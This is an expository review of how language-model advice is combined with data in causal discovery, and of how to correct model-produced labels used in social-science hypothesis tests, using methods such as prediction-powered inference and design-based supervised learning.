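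False arrows are most common in large graphs, because nearly all pairs of variables in them have no arrow between them. On a medical network with 186 variables, fewer than one in 50 of the proposed arrows was correct. Kumar and colleagues also tried offering both directions and "no direct edge" as options in a single question, but this didn't reliably help. On the same network, Llama 3.3 70B chose a direction for 91% of the pairs that have no arrow.

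Some of these errors may come from asking about only two variables, because whether a cause is direct depends on which other variables are in the graph. The published graphs also reflect their makers' choices, so a few of the "false" arrows may be defensible. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better.

### Graphs the model has seen before

Many tests of causal advice use a few public networks that have been online for decades. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 had memorized these networks by giving it a network's name and part of its contents and asking for the rest.

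When the prompt listed the variables but no arrows, GPT-4 reproduced three small networks (Asia, Cancer and Earthquake) with an F1 of 1 and scored 0.36 to 0.49 on three larger ones. Anyone who knows some medicine can draw an arrow from smoking to lung cancer, so a perfect score doesn't prove memorization. But general knowledge doesn't easily explain how GPT-4 listed the Alarm network's 37 variables with an F1 of 1 when given only the network's name. The results are noisy, though. Given only the name Asia, GPT-4 scored 0.75 on the variables when asked for them alone, but 0.25 when asked for the arrows as well.

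Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs that experts had published after 2021, when the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended. They cover Alzheimer's disease, the effects of COVID-19 on breathing, the wider complications of COVID-19, and bus delays in Sweden. GPT-4 recalled nothing about them when given only their names. Even with the full list of variables for the Alzheimer's graph, it scored 0 when asked for the dataset's arrows. It did much better when asked about causes and effects, so the test seems to measure recall more than knowledge.

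The model built each graph by going through the variables and listing what each one affects. It scored 0.93 on the Asia graph, which has eight variables, and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph, which has 11. Combining its answers with data raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. The next table gives detailed results for one version of the PC algorithm. Those results differ slightly from the scores given here.

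| Graph | Variables | Data alone | Model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and breathing | 11 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays | 11 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole gap in scores between the Asia and Alzheimer's graphs. The five Alzheimer's experts disagreed substantially, and the final graph keeps every arrow that at least two of them drew, so a sixth expert might also have scored poorly. The COVID-19 breathing graph is better evidence of real knowledge. GPT-4 found only 45% of that graph's arrows, but 90% of the arrows it proposed were correct.

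The combined method beat both of its sources on all four graphs, although no method worked on the largest. When the data were simulated differently, one version of PC no longer improved on bus delays, scoring 0.72 with or without the model. Srivastava and colleagues simulated the data from the experts' graphs, so a high score shows agreement with the experts and not necessarily with the disease or the bus network.

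### Fixed constraints and soft preferences

The combined method in these tests treats the model's advice as a fixed constraint. PC cannot delete a connection the model proposed, even if a test finds the two variables independent, and the model's directions take priority over those PC would infer. This assumes that every proposed arrow is right. More data can correct other mistakes in the graph, but not a false arrow that PC has to keep.

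One wrong constraint can also cause errors elsewhere in the graph. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract example, illustrated here with smoking. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and gum disease, which don't affect one another, but the advice is that smoking has no connection to any of them. PC would have to hold smoking fixed to delete the connection between two of the diseases, but it only considers variables that are still connected to the pair. It therefore keeps three false connections and misses all three true ones, giving an F1 of 0 even with unlimited data and perfect tests.

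Several methods limit the harm from wrong advice by using it only where the data don't settle the answer. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses the model's answers to direct the connections that the independence pattern leaves undirected. Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, first find the connections from data and then ask a model for their directions. They repeat each question five times and shuffle the order of the options, because models sometimes favor whichever comes first. The program keeps a direction only if it wins the vote under both orders, doesn't contradict the independence tests and doesn't create a cycle. It then holds these directions fixed and derives others from them.

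This method beat existing methods across 13 benchmarks. But the guarantee that the derived arrows are sound assumes that the independence tests are perfect and that the starting arrows are compatible with the data. If a surviving arrow is wrong, the program may not recover the true graph. In the training example, the arrow from skill to training would pass the checks because it creates no cycle and the data contain no independence for it to contradict.

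A soft preference lets the data outweigh the advice. *A Causal Energy Prior for Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) penalizes each candidate graph according to its distance from the advised one. If the true graph's penalty is 5, it becomes more probable than the advised graph only when the data are more than $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable under the true graph. The penalty stays the same as the sample grows. If each observation adds 0.01 on average to the logarithm of that ratio, 500 observations are enough to cancel the bad advice, and further data will overturn it.

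Data can correct a soft preference about many arrows, but only where the advised graph and the true graph fit the data differently. In the training example, the usual scores are the same for every causal order, however many workers are in the study. Only the advice separates the graphs, so an advised graph that starts out 148 times as probable as the true one stays that way.

Hiremath and colleagues object to soft preferences more broadly because some methods adjust the independence tests to favor the advice. An adjusted test no longer has a known error rate, and it may keep giving wrong answers even in large samples. The objection is sound for adjusted tests but doesn't apply to a fixed penalty on whole graphs.

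An analyst can also avoid committing to one graph. *CausalGuard* (2026) generates candidate graphs from a model's answers, removes some of them with independence tests, and weights the rest by a score computed from the data. It then combines the effect estimates from the remaining graphs. The results are robust to bad advice when the data are informative, a condition that again excludes cases like the training example. If the advice gave a weight of 80% to the graph with skill first and 20% to the true graph, a simple weighted average of the two effect estimates would be $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.5$, or 0.26.

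### Advice that only orders the tests

Hiremath and colleagues' own method, Guess2Graph, uses the graph proposed by a language model only to choose which independence tests to run first, starting with the connections missing from that graph. It deletes a connection only when a test supports the deletion.

The order matters because tests on small samples can be wrong. PC deletes a connection if any one of its tests finds independence, so each extra test raises the risk of deleting a true connection. If a variable has three other neighbors, there are eight ways to choose which of them to hold fixed, including none, and each requires a test. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding independence, and the errors are unrelated, a true connection survives with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. If the program has already removed two false neighbors, only two tests remain, and the probability rises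 to $0.95^2$, or 90%.

If the tests were perfect, the order would make no difference, because they would eventually remove every false connection and keep every true one. As the sample grows, the tests approach perfection, so the result approaches the true set of connections whatever the model proposed. This property is called consistency, and methods that use fixed constraints lose it.

The guarantee assumes that the tests become accurate with enough data, that the graph has no cycles, and that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones. It also assumes that effects never cancel out exactly. If training raised wages by 0.3 through skill and lowered them by 0.3 directly, training and wages would appear unrelated in the data, and PC would delete a true connection.

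A further theorem covers small samples. If the model is right about each connection at least half the time, the expected chance of recovering all the connections is at least as high as with a random order, and it rises with the model's accuracy. This holds for the whole of a redesigned version of PC, but only within each round of tests for standard PC. The theorem assumes that the model's errors are independent and equally likely for every pair. Kumar and colleagues' results make the assumption of equal error rates doubtful, since the models they tested made more errors on indirect causes than on unrelated variables.

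Hiremath and colleagues tested the method on measurements of 11 proteins, using samples of 100. As simulated advice became more accurate, the F1 for connections rose by more than 30 percentage points in the redesigned version but barely changed in standard PC. With advice from Claude Opus 4.1, the redesigned version gained 15% and scored about 10 points higher than the methods that used data alone. The protein network dates from 2005 and is a common benchmark, so the model may have learned it in training. When simulated advice was worse than random, F1 fell by about 8%, so bad advice can do harm in small samples even when the method is consistent in large ones.

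When Mohsin and colleagues ran Guess2Graph with standard PC on other networks, it raised the F1 for connections by only 0.025 with 500 observations and 0.014 with 2,000. The advice affects which variables the program connects, but arrowheads come only from the data, so in the training example Guess2Graph would at best return three connections with no directions. It couldn't report the wrong effect of 0.2, but it also couldn't use a correct answer about skill and training.

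### Choosing between advice and data

When a model and a statistical method disagree about a direction, an analyst could use whichever is more reliable for that kind of question. Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, train a program to make that choice:

1. Collect pairs of variables with known directions.
2. Get one answer for each pair from a language model, which reads only a text description, and another from a statistical method, which uses only the numbers.
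3. Keep the pairs on which the two answers differ. Exactly one of them is right.
4. Train a classifier to predict from the description which one it is.
5. For a new pair, use the answer that the classifier selects.

The Tübingen pairs are a public collection of about 100 real examples of cause and effect, such as the age and height of a sea snail. On the test pairs, GPT-4o was right 75% of the time and a statistical method called bQCD 69%. A trained combination of the two was right 80% of the time, while choosing between them at random gave 74%. With GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o, the trained combination reached 82%. Combining GPT-4o with a weaker statistical method, which had 44% accuracy, did not improve on GPT-4o alone.

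The test half contained only about 50 pairs, so the gain for GPT-4o was two or three pairs. The effect was clearer with simulated advisers that were right 95% of the time in biology, economics and physics and 5% of the time in climate and medicine. These advisers were right on 54% of pairs overall, and another statistical method, RECI, was right on 65%, but combining the two reached 87%. The classifier learned from at most 36 disagreements where to trust the advice.

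Learning to defer assumes that the labeled pairs resemble the new question and that the description contains some clue to where the model is weak. It can't help when both sources give the same wrong answer. Its statistical methods also need assumptions about noise or mechanisms, because correlation alone can't determine the causal direction between two variables. Clivio and colleagues acknowledge that language models are known to have memorized the Tübingen pairs, so a classifier trained on them may learn to rely too heavily on the model for new variables. They have outlined how to extend the method to larger graphs but have no results yet.

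### What advice adds to a coin flip

Researchers who compute F1 for directions count an undirected connection as a missed arrow. A random direction is right half the time, so any method that fills in directions will look useful. Mohsin and colleagues therefore included a coin flip as a control. They simulated data from five standard networks, ran PC and a second algorithm on the data, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the connections left undirected. The model answered each question ten times, and the program considered a direction only if at least six answers agreed on it.

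The model's directions raised F1 by 0.186 on average. Choosing directions by coin flip raised it by 0.104, more than half as much. The difference of 0.083 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.146) is the part that depends on the model's knowledge. The interval is wide because there were only five networks.

A separate check confirmed that the model used the variables' meanings. When asked which of two connected variables causes the other, it answered correctly 89% of the time. Leaving out the network's name lowered this only to 87%, but attaching the descriptions to the wrong variables lowered it to 55%. The model may still have recognized some of the networks, since they included well-known ones such as Asia and Alarm.

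Mohsin and colleagues also tested whether asking the model about unstable arrows works better than asking about the same number of randomly chosen ones. They refitted each graph to 25 resampled versions of the data and marked an arrow as unstable if, among the refitted graphs that gave it a direction, fewer than three-quarters agreed on that direction. The test did not establish an advantage for asking about unstable arrows. The difference was positive in two of the four main settings and negative in the other two, and every interval included zero.

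### How many graphs a guarantee needs

An analyst might accept a model's arrows only when the repeated answers agree strongly enough, and test on known graphs how strong the agreement must be. Mohsin and colleagues work out how many graphs that takes. For each calibration graph, the analyst computes the share of accepted arrows that are wrong. Suppose the analyst compares $K$ thresholds for agreement, wants the average share of wrong arrows to stay below $\alpha$, and tolerates a probability $\eta$ that the guarantee fails. Even if the model makes no mistakes during calibration, the number of graphs must satisfy

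$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(K/\eta)}{2\alpha^2}.$$

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent results is likely to fall from its true value. With ten thresholds, a 5% failure probability and an error limit $\alpha$ of 10%, the right-hand side is $\ln(200)/0.02$, or 264.9, so the analyst needs at least 265 graphs. If 5% of the accepted arrows are wrong on average during calibration, $\alpha-0.05$ replaces $\alpha$ and the analyst needs at least 1,060 graphs.

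Asking more questions about the same graph doesn't help, because errors within a graph may be related and each graph counts only once. The graphs must also be independent and typical of the new problem. Mohsin and colleagues had ten graphs for undirected connections and nine for unstable arrows. Their settings, with six thresholds and a 10% failure probability, required 205 graphs, so the certified procedure accepted no advice. A tighter bound would reduce a requirement of 265 graphs to 51, provided that no accepted arrow in any of them is wrong. Kumar and colleagues drew their six networks from a collection of only 35.

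Even a valid certificate that at most 10% of the arrows are wrong would not guarantee that the whole graph is correct. One wrong arrow among ten meets that limit but rules out the true graph. If each answer is right 89% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right about 31% of the time.

Mohsin and colleagues therefore tested a more tolerant rule, which keeps every graph that disagrees with at most $k$ of the model's arrows. The analyst estimates the effect under each remaining graph and reports an interval that covers all the results. In one experiment, the starting set contained the true graph and every other graph with the same independence pattern. The table gives averages over three networks.

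| Graphs kept | True graph kept | Interval contains true effect | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without advice | 100% | 98% | 1.26 |
| At most four disagreements | 100% | 98% | 1.20 |
| No disagreements | 33% | 56% | 0.17 |

Requiring graphs to satisfy all the advice made the intervals much narrower, but they missed the true effect almost half the time. In 31% of cases no graph satisfied all the advice, so there was no interval, which counts as a miss. The strict rule always kept the true graph for the Asia network but never for the other two. Allowing four disagreements with the advice was safe but made the intervals only 5% narrower than using no advice.

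In practice, the starting set has to come from data. When Mohsin and colleagues built it from data, the stored set contained the true graph in only three of 80 planned tasks. A broader search raised this to six, but the average set grew from 45 graphs to about 4,300. With the narrower sets, the reported intervals contained the true effect 60% of the time, although each graph's interval was meant to have 95% coverage. Filtering the sets with a calibrated tolerance for disagreement left the figure at 60%, and requiring graphs to agree with all the advice lowered it to 44%.

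## Model-produced labels in hypothesis tests

Besides asking models about coefficients, genes and arrows, researchers ask them to produce data, as in the earlier example of hostile comments on two news sites. The researcher writes a definition of the category, and the model applies it to every text. The researcher then uses the labels in a regression as if an expert had read each text. The same procedure works for photographs, video clips, essays and medical notes.

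*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers about using model-produced labels and found that 85 recommended it, at least under certain conditions. Only four mentioned that wrong labels can lead to false conclusions in the later analysis. Researchers who check the labels usually report overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the errors fall equally on the groups being compared.

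### Errors that favor one group

Suppose the researcher has 1,000 texts from each of two groups, and 20% of the texts in each group are hostile. The model's sensitivity, the share of hostile texts it labels as hostile, is 90%. Its false positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly labels as hostile. With a true share $p$, sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$, the measured share is

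$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If the false positive rate is 5% in both groups, the measured share is 22% in both, so the comparison is right even though the level is slightly wrong. Error rates that are the same in both groups shrink real differences, because the measured gap is $s-f$, or 0.85, times the true one. A real gap of 10 points would be measured as 8.5. The researcher may miss a small effect but has no extra risk of finding one that isn't there.

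Now suppose people in the second group use more sarcasm, which the model often mislabels as hostile, so the false positive rate in that group is 10%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile texts labeled hostile | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Other texts labeled hostile | 40 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Measured share | 22% | 26% |
| Accuracy of the labels | 94% | 90% |

The gap of 4 points has a standard error of

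$$\sqrt{\frac{0.22\times0.78}{1000}+\frac{0.26\times0.74}{1000}}=0.019,$$

so it is about 2.1 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.036. Sampling noise would move the result up or down in any one study, but about 55% of such studies would report a significant difference, where the 5% threshold promises 5%. More data makes this worse. With 10,000 texts per group, the same false gap is 6.6 standard errors wide and nearly every study would report it.

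The problem is more severe for rare categories, because almost all the texts are then potential false positives. If only 1% of texts in each group were hostile, the same model would measure 5.9% and 10.8%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about content moderation, and discusses an old remedy, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which solves the formula for the true share:

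$$p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

Correcting with each group's own false positive rate gives 20% for both groups. But a researcher who measures one false positive rate for the whole dataset gets 7.5%. Correcting with that rate gives 17.6% and 22.4%, which widens the false gap from 4 points to 4.8.

A less accurate labeler can bias an estimate less than a more accurate one. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug multiplied the odds of a side effect by 2.7. A labeler that flipped 15% of all labels at random gave an estimate of 1.9. Another was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the real side effects among treated patients, which lowered the estimate to 1.4. A third was 93.8% accurate but missed 30% of the side effects among untreated patients, which raised the estimate to 4.2.

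The label can also be the explanatory variable, as when a model reads career profiles to determine who has had management training and the researcher compares the pay of workers with and without it. Suppose 800 of 1,000 workers have had training and earn €60,000 on average, while the other 200 earn €50,000. The model never labels an untrained worker as trained, but it misses 30% of the trained ones, which puts 240 of them in the comparison group. If those 240 also earn €60,000 on average, they raise the comparison group's average pay to about €55,500, and the apparent benefit of training falls from €10,000 to about €4,500. If they earn €65,000 on average, the apparent benefit disappears.

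Every "trained" label in this example is correct, so a researcher who checks a sample of them will find no errors. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) criticizes this common check and recommends measuring how many real cases the model finds in each group and examining which ones it misses. In the paper's LinkedIn data, the model missed mostly better-paid cases, and those misses accounted for all the bias.

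### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors matter in practice. They collected 37 labeling tasks from published social science, such as detecting humor, the political leaning of tweets, or the topic of a party manifesto, all with human labels. They formed 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another. About half the groupings came from information in the original data, such as the author's sex, and the rest from keywords. Eighteen models labeled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran one regression with the human labels and one with each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions.

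They distinguish four kinds of error. The last column gives the results for GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall risk.

| Error | Result with human labels | Result with model labels | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | No significant difference | Significant difference | 26% |
| Type II | Significant difference | No significant difference | 32% |
| Type S (sign) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% |
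| Type M (magnitude) | Significant difference | Same direction, wrong size | Size off by about 40% on average |

The best models reached a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and the smallest in about half. Each figure is the average of two error rates, one for cases where the human labels show no difference (26% for GPT-4o) and one for cases where they show a difference (36%). The figures exclude Type M errors.

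Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because the benchmark is whether the human labels gave a p-value below 0.05, and a change from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a wrong conclusion. The error rate was highest near that threshold, at close to 70%. But errors were also frequent far from it, and a false positive rate of 26% is much too high for a test that is meant to have a rate of 5%. The tasks may also have been easier than real ones, because the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed.

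High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task about school essays, some combinations of model and prompt had F1 scores of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement among the human annotators didn't predict this risk.

Prompt wording was a weak predictor of wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to find which features of a labeling setup are associated with wrong conclusions. Whether the prompt contained examples, and how detailed it was, accounted for less than 1% of the variation the regression explained, compared with 21% for the task. However, the regression explained only 15% of the total variation. It also held label accuracy fixed, so it leaves out any benefit a better prompt brings by making the labels more accurate.

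A prompt that has little effect on average can still reverse an individual result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the wrong direction. Chance partly explains the first figure. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, and 90 tests with a 5% error rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time if they were independent, which these were not. The second figure is harder to explain by chance. In either case, a researcher who tries many setups and reports only one can support almost any claim.

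### Results with newer models

All 18 models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. They belong to the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, and most are small. Later studies use newer models but cover far fewer hypotheses.

Yang and Wang had eight models score essays from a randomized trial of a reading program with 5,494 schoolchildren. Human raters' scores had given an effect of 0.44. Every model's scores gave a significant positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human raters gave one of the smaller estimates. Random scoring errors would tend to shrink a standardized effect, which may be why all eight estimates were below 0.44. Their second case used a study that had found that Russian state television reports tend to credit officials for good economic news. Some models' labels supported this finding, while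 others pointed to the opposite pattern, in which officials are blamed for bad news.

In *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026), Zhu and Gligorić used models to label the sentiment of characters in 900 clips from the sitcom *Friends*. In the human labels, main characters had about 31% higher odds of expressing negative sentiment than supporting characters. In the labels from the most accurate setup, in which GPT-4o-mini read only the transcript, main characters had 35% lower odds, and the difference was significant. Even this setup was only 61% accurate. The published estimates come from GPT-4o-mini, an old, cheap model, but the researchers report similar trends for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3.

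Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a defense against researchers who pick a setup because it gives the result they want. The researcher publishes the full procedure in advance, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterward, which nobody could have tuned the prompt for. They tested this with 20 models and 11 setups on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none, and whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days, which should be true half the time. When a setup gave a false result on one model, the next model failed to reproduce it in 74% of cases for the reviews and 73% for the diets.

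The diet result is weak evidence. The researchers counted a setup as misleading if it favored the second day in at least 53% of 100 cases. Random guessing would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and a second round would then fall short 69% of the time. The review task doesn't have this problem, because a correct labeler would find no AI reviews. Even in that task, the defense only prevents deliberate selection. It doesn't protect an honest researcher whose model misreads sarcasm in one group if the next model misreads it too.

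### Correcting the estimate with human labels

Researchers can measure the model's errors instead of assuming that they are small. Prediction-powered inference, which takes its name from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), combines model labels for many texts with reference labels for a few. A reference label is one that a trusted human assigns. In the version described by Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, the estimated share for one group is

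$$\hat p=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\lambda f_j\right).$$

The first sum runs over $N$ texts that have only a model label $f_i$, which is 1 for hostile and 0 otherwise. The second runs over $n$ other texts that have both a model label $f_j$ and a human label $y_j$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. When $\lambda$ is 1, the estimate is the share of the $N$ texts that the model labels hostile, plus the average of $y_j - f_j$ over the $n$ texts.

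In the hostility example, suppose a human labels 200 further texts from each group. In the first group, the human finds 40 hostile texts and the model 44, on average, so the correction is −2 points and the estimate falls from 22% to 20%. In the second group, the averages are 40 and 52, so the correction is −6 points, the estimate falls from 26% to 20%, and the expected difference between the groups returns to zero.

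The price is a larger standard error, because the correction comes from only 200 texts per group. For $\lambda=1$, the squared standard error of the difference is the sum over both groups of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}.$$

The variance of $f$ is 0.172 in the first group and 0.192 in the second. The difference $y-f$ is zero for most texts, and its variance is 0.060 in the first group and 0.096 in the second. With $N=1000$ and $n=200$ per group, the standard error is 0.034, compared with 0.040 using the 400 human labels alone.

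| Method | Expected difference | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 4 points | 0.019 | 3.7 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.040 | 7.8 points |
| Both, $\lambda=1$ | 0 | 0.034 | 6.6 points |
| Both, best $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.028 | 5.5 points |

The last row sets $\lambda$ to 0.66 for the first group and 0.55 for the second, the values that minimize the standard error. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 400 human labels per group, so using the model halves the human labeling needed. In practice the researcher has to estimate $\lambda$ from the data, which reduces precision slightly.

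Gao, Sicilia and Shi compare translation systems and show that, when there are far more machine-scored texts than human-scored ones, the share of human work saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and automatic score differences. The same algebra applies to labels. A correlation of 0.8 between model and human labels saves at most 64% of the human work, and a correlation of 0.4 at most 16%. A model's labels can be biased and still be useful, as long as they distinguish one text from another.

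### Design-based supervised learning

A similar method, design-based supervised learning, is convenient for regressions with several variables, and it lets the chance of receiving a human label differ from text to text. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, give its standard form. The researcher replaces the label of each text with

$$\tilde y_i=g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-g_i),$$

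where $g_i$ is a prediction of the human label, $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing the text for human labeling, and $R_i$ is 1 if the text was chosen and 0 if not. The prediction comes from a small statistical model that learns, from the human-labeled texts, how human labels depend on the model's label and on the other variables in the regression. It can therefore learn that "hostile" means less in the second group than in the first. To avoid overfitting, the prediction for each text comes from a version fitted to other texts.

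Suppose $g_i$ is 0.3 for a hostile text, and one text in ten is chosen for a human label. If this text isn't chosen, its value stays at 0.3. If it is, the value becomes $0.3+10\times0.7=7.3$. The average is $0.9\times0.3+0.1\times7.3=1$, the correct label. For a text that isn't hostile, the same calculation gives 0. The method is right on average however bad the predictions are, but bad predictions make the values vary more. With a prediction of 0.9 for the hostile text, the two possible values would be 0.9 and 1.9.

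*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) tested the method on data from published political science, including a study of how often news articles convey a political threat. It simulated a researcher hand-labeling 10 or 20% of the texts. The corrected estimates closely matched those from the full set of human labels, whichever language model supplied the other labels. But they were less certain, which in some cases changed whether a result was significant.

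### The loss of power

Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off on a larger scale. When they mixed human labels into the model's labels without a correction, the false positive rate stayed at 30 to 38%. Design-based supervised learning and the related method of confidence-driven inference both lowered it, and confidence-driven inference reached the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But both methods missed real effects much more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

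The simplest alternative was to discard the model's labels. With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate fell to around 10%, but a study with so few labels rarely detects an effect. In the hostility example, 50 human labels per group give a standard error of 0.08, so only a gap of at least about 16 points would be significant. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, labels assigned at random also had a low false positive rate, at 8%, but they missed 93% of real effects.

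With 1,000 human labels, using them alone gave a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time and offered the best balance between the two kinds of error. This is surprising because, according to the formulas, a well-tuned correction should be at least as precise as the human labels alone. One likely reason is that many of the datasets had only a few thousand texts. Once a human has labeled 1,000 of 2,000 texts, the model's labels can add little information, and estimating the extra quantities the correction needs may add more error than those labels remove. A researcher with 1,000 human labels and a million texts has more to gain from the correction.

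The *Friends* clips are an example of this trade-off. A prediction-powered correction restored the right sign to the estimate for negative sentiment, with odds about 21% higher for main characters. But the 95% interval ran from about 63% lower to four and a half times as high, so the correction removed a false finding without recovering the true one.

A model gives the same label whether it is 55% or 99% sure that a comment is hostile. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for probabilities and compared these with the labels derived from them, on data about hate speech, protests and opinion in news sentences. With a few hundred human labels, the plain prediction-powered correction ($\lambda=1$) using yes-or-no labels was less accurate than the human labels alone for all three models on the hate speech and protest data. Using the probabilities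 instead lowered the error by 3 to 21%. Design-based supervised learning with probabilities beat human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

On the protest data, though, the uncorrected model output had a lower total error than any corrected version. Its bias was evidently smaller than the noise that 450 human labels introduce. A good model can therefore give the best single estimate without correction. The researcher needs human labels to tell whether it does, and the uncorrected confidence interval still ignores the bias.

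### Imperfect, scarce or missing human labels

Several papers from 2026 address cases where the standard correction is hard to use. Human labels are often wrong too, and a correction based on them reproduces their errors. If the human coders in the hostility example misread sarcasm as often as the model does, the corrected shares will still be 22% and 26%.

Chew and Williams address this by using an expert's decisions to correct ordinary coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. Two coders label a random sample of texts, and the expert decides the right label for a random part of that sample. The expert may review a larger share of the texts on which the coders disagree. In one simulated setup with 50,000 texts, coders labeled about 5,000 and the expert about 1,250. When the coders' labels contained useful information, typical errors were 10 to 17% smaller than with the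 expert's labels alone.

Researchers also need fewer human labels if they concentrate them on texts where the answer is uncertain. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns during labeling which texts to send to a human. It also lets the researcher stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. It needed about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best existing method, to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answer to another's. So far it estimates only averages, not regression coefficients.

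A researcher who has no human labels can compare labels from several models. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, show how to recover correct estimates from three or more sets of model labels. Their method assumes that the models' errors are independent after accounting for the true label and the measured features of the text. This assumption fails if the models share mistakes for other reasons. They offer tests that can detect some violations, and they present the method as a complement to human labels.

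### Which texts the humans label, and what the label means

The corrections that rely on human labels make no assumption about the model's errors, but they require the researcher to choose the texts at random, with a known, nonzero probability for each text. Suppose the researcher in the hostility example has humans label whichever texts are easiest to read. In the second group, these texts contain little sarcasm, and the false positive rate among them is only 5%. The correction for that group is then −2 points instead of −6, and the estimate is 24%. The false gap of 4 points returns, and the researcher now believes it is real because it remains after a correction. Reusing labels from an earlier project can cause the same problem. Oversampling difficult texts is fine, as long as the researcher records the probabilities and uses them in the formula.

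Experts must also be able to apply the category to the texts. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a text may not contain the information a definition requires. If a protest counts only above a certain crowd size and the article doesn't give one, even an expert can't assign the label. Some definitions of fake news depend on facts about the news outlet, which a single quoted sentence doesn't reveal. A vote among several experts will still produce a label in such cases, but it will be based on guesses.

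*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to check how well experts agree before involving a model. If the experts agree only moderately, there is little reason to expect a model to match them closely. The guide also recommends deciding in advance how much agreement between model and experts the analysis needs, and keeping the expert-labeled texts out of the prompt. Otherwise a researcher can keep adjusting the prompt until it fits those texts and mistake the fit for accuracy.

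Even when experts agree on how to apply a definition, they may disagree about which definition to use. Mamaev and colleagues had three models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including terrorism and hate speech. Changing the definition altered between 3 and 61% of the labels, depending on the model and the concept. Rewording a definition without changing its meaning altered 1 to 22%, always fewer than changing the definition did. A 2024 revision to one protest database's definition lowered the share of texts that counted as protests by 1.7 to 8.5 points. This shift can exceed the 4-point false gap in the hostility example, and human labels can't correct it, because experts who follow the new definition will produce the same shift.

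## Factual claims checked against databases

A model that labels comments is given the text, but a model asked what a gene does usually answers from memory. Its answer is a factual claim, such as "BRCA1 takes part in DNA repair." Biologists have collected more than a million such facts in public databases, so a program can look up a claim before anyone relies on it.

A single false claim can produce many errors if it goes unchecked. Suppose a model wrongly claims that gene A drives a lung disease, and a researcher adds this to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. If the graph already lists ten drugs that block gene A, a program searching for treatments will propose all ten because of that one false link. Longer chains of reasoning are more likely to fail, because every link has to be right.

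Some knowledge graphs are extended by a program trained on their existing links. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) trained a program on 6,157 links that two language models had approved, and the program then proposed thousands of new ones. It would have learned from any false links among the 6,157 as well. The same two models checked the new links, so an error that both models make could get through both rounds of checking.

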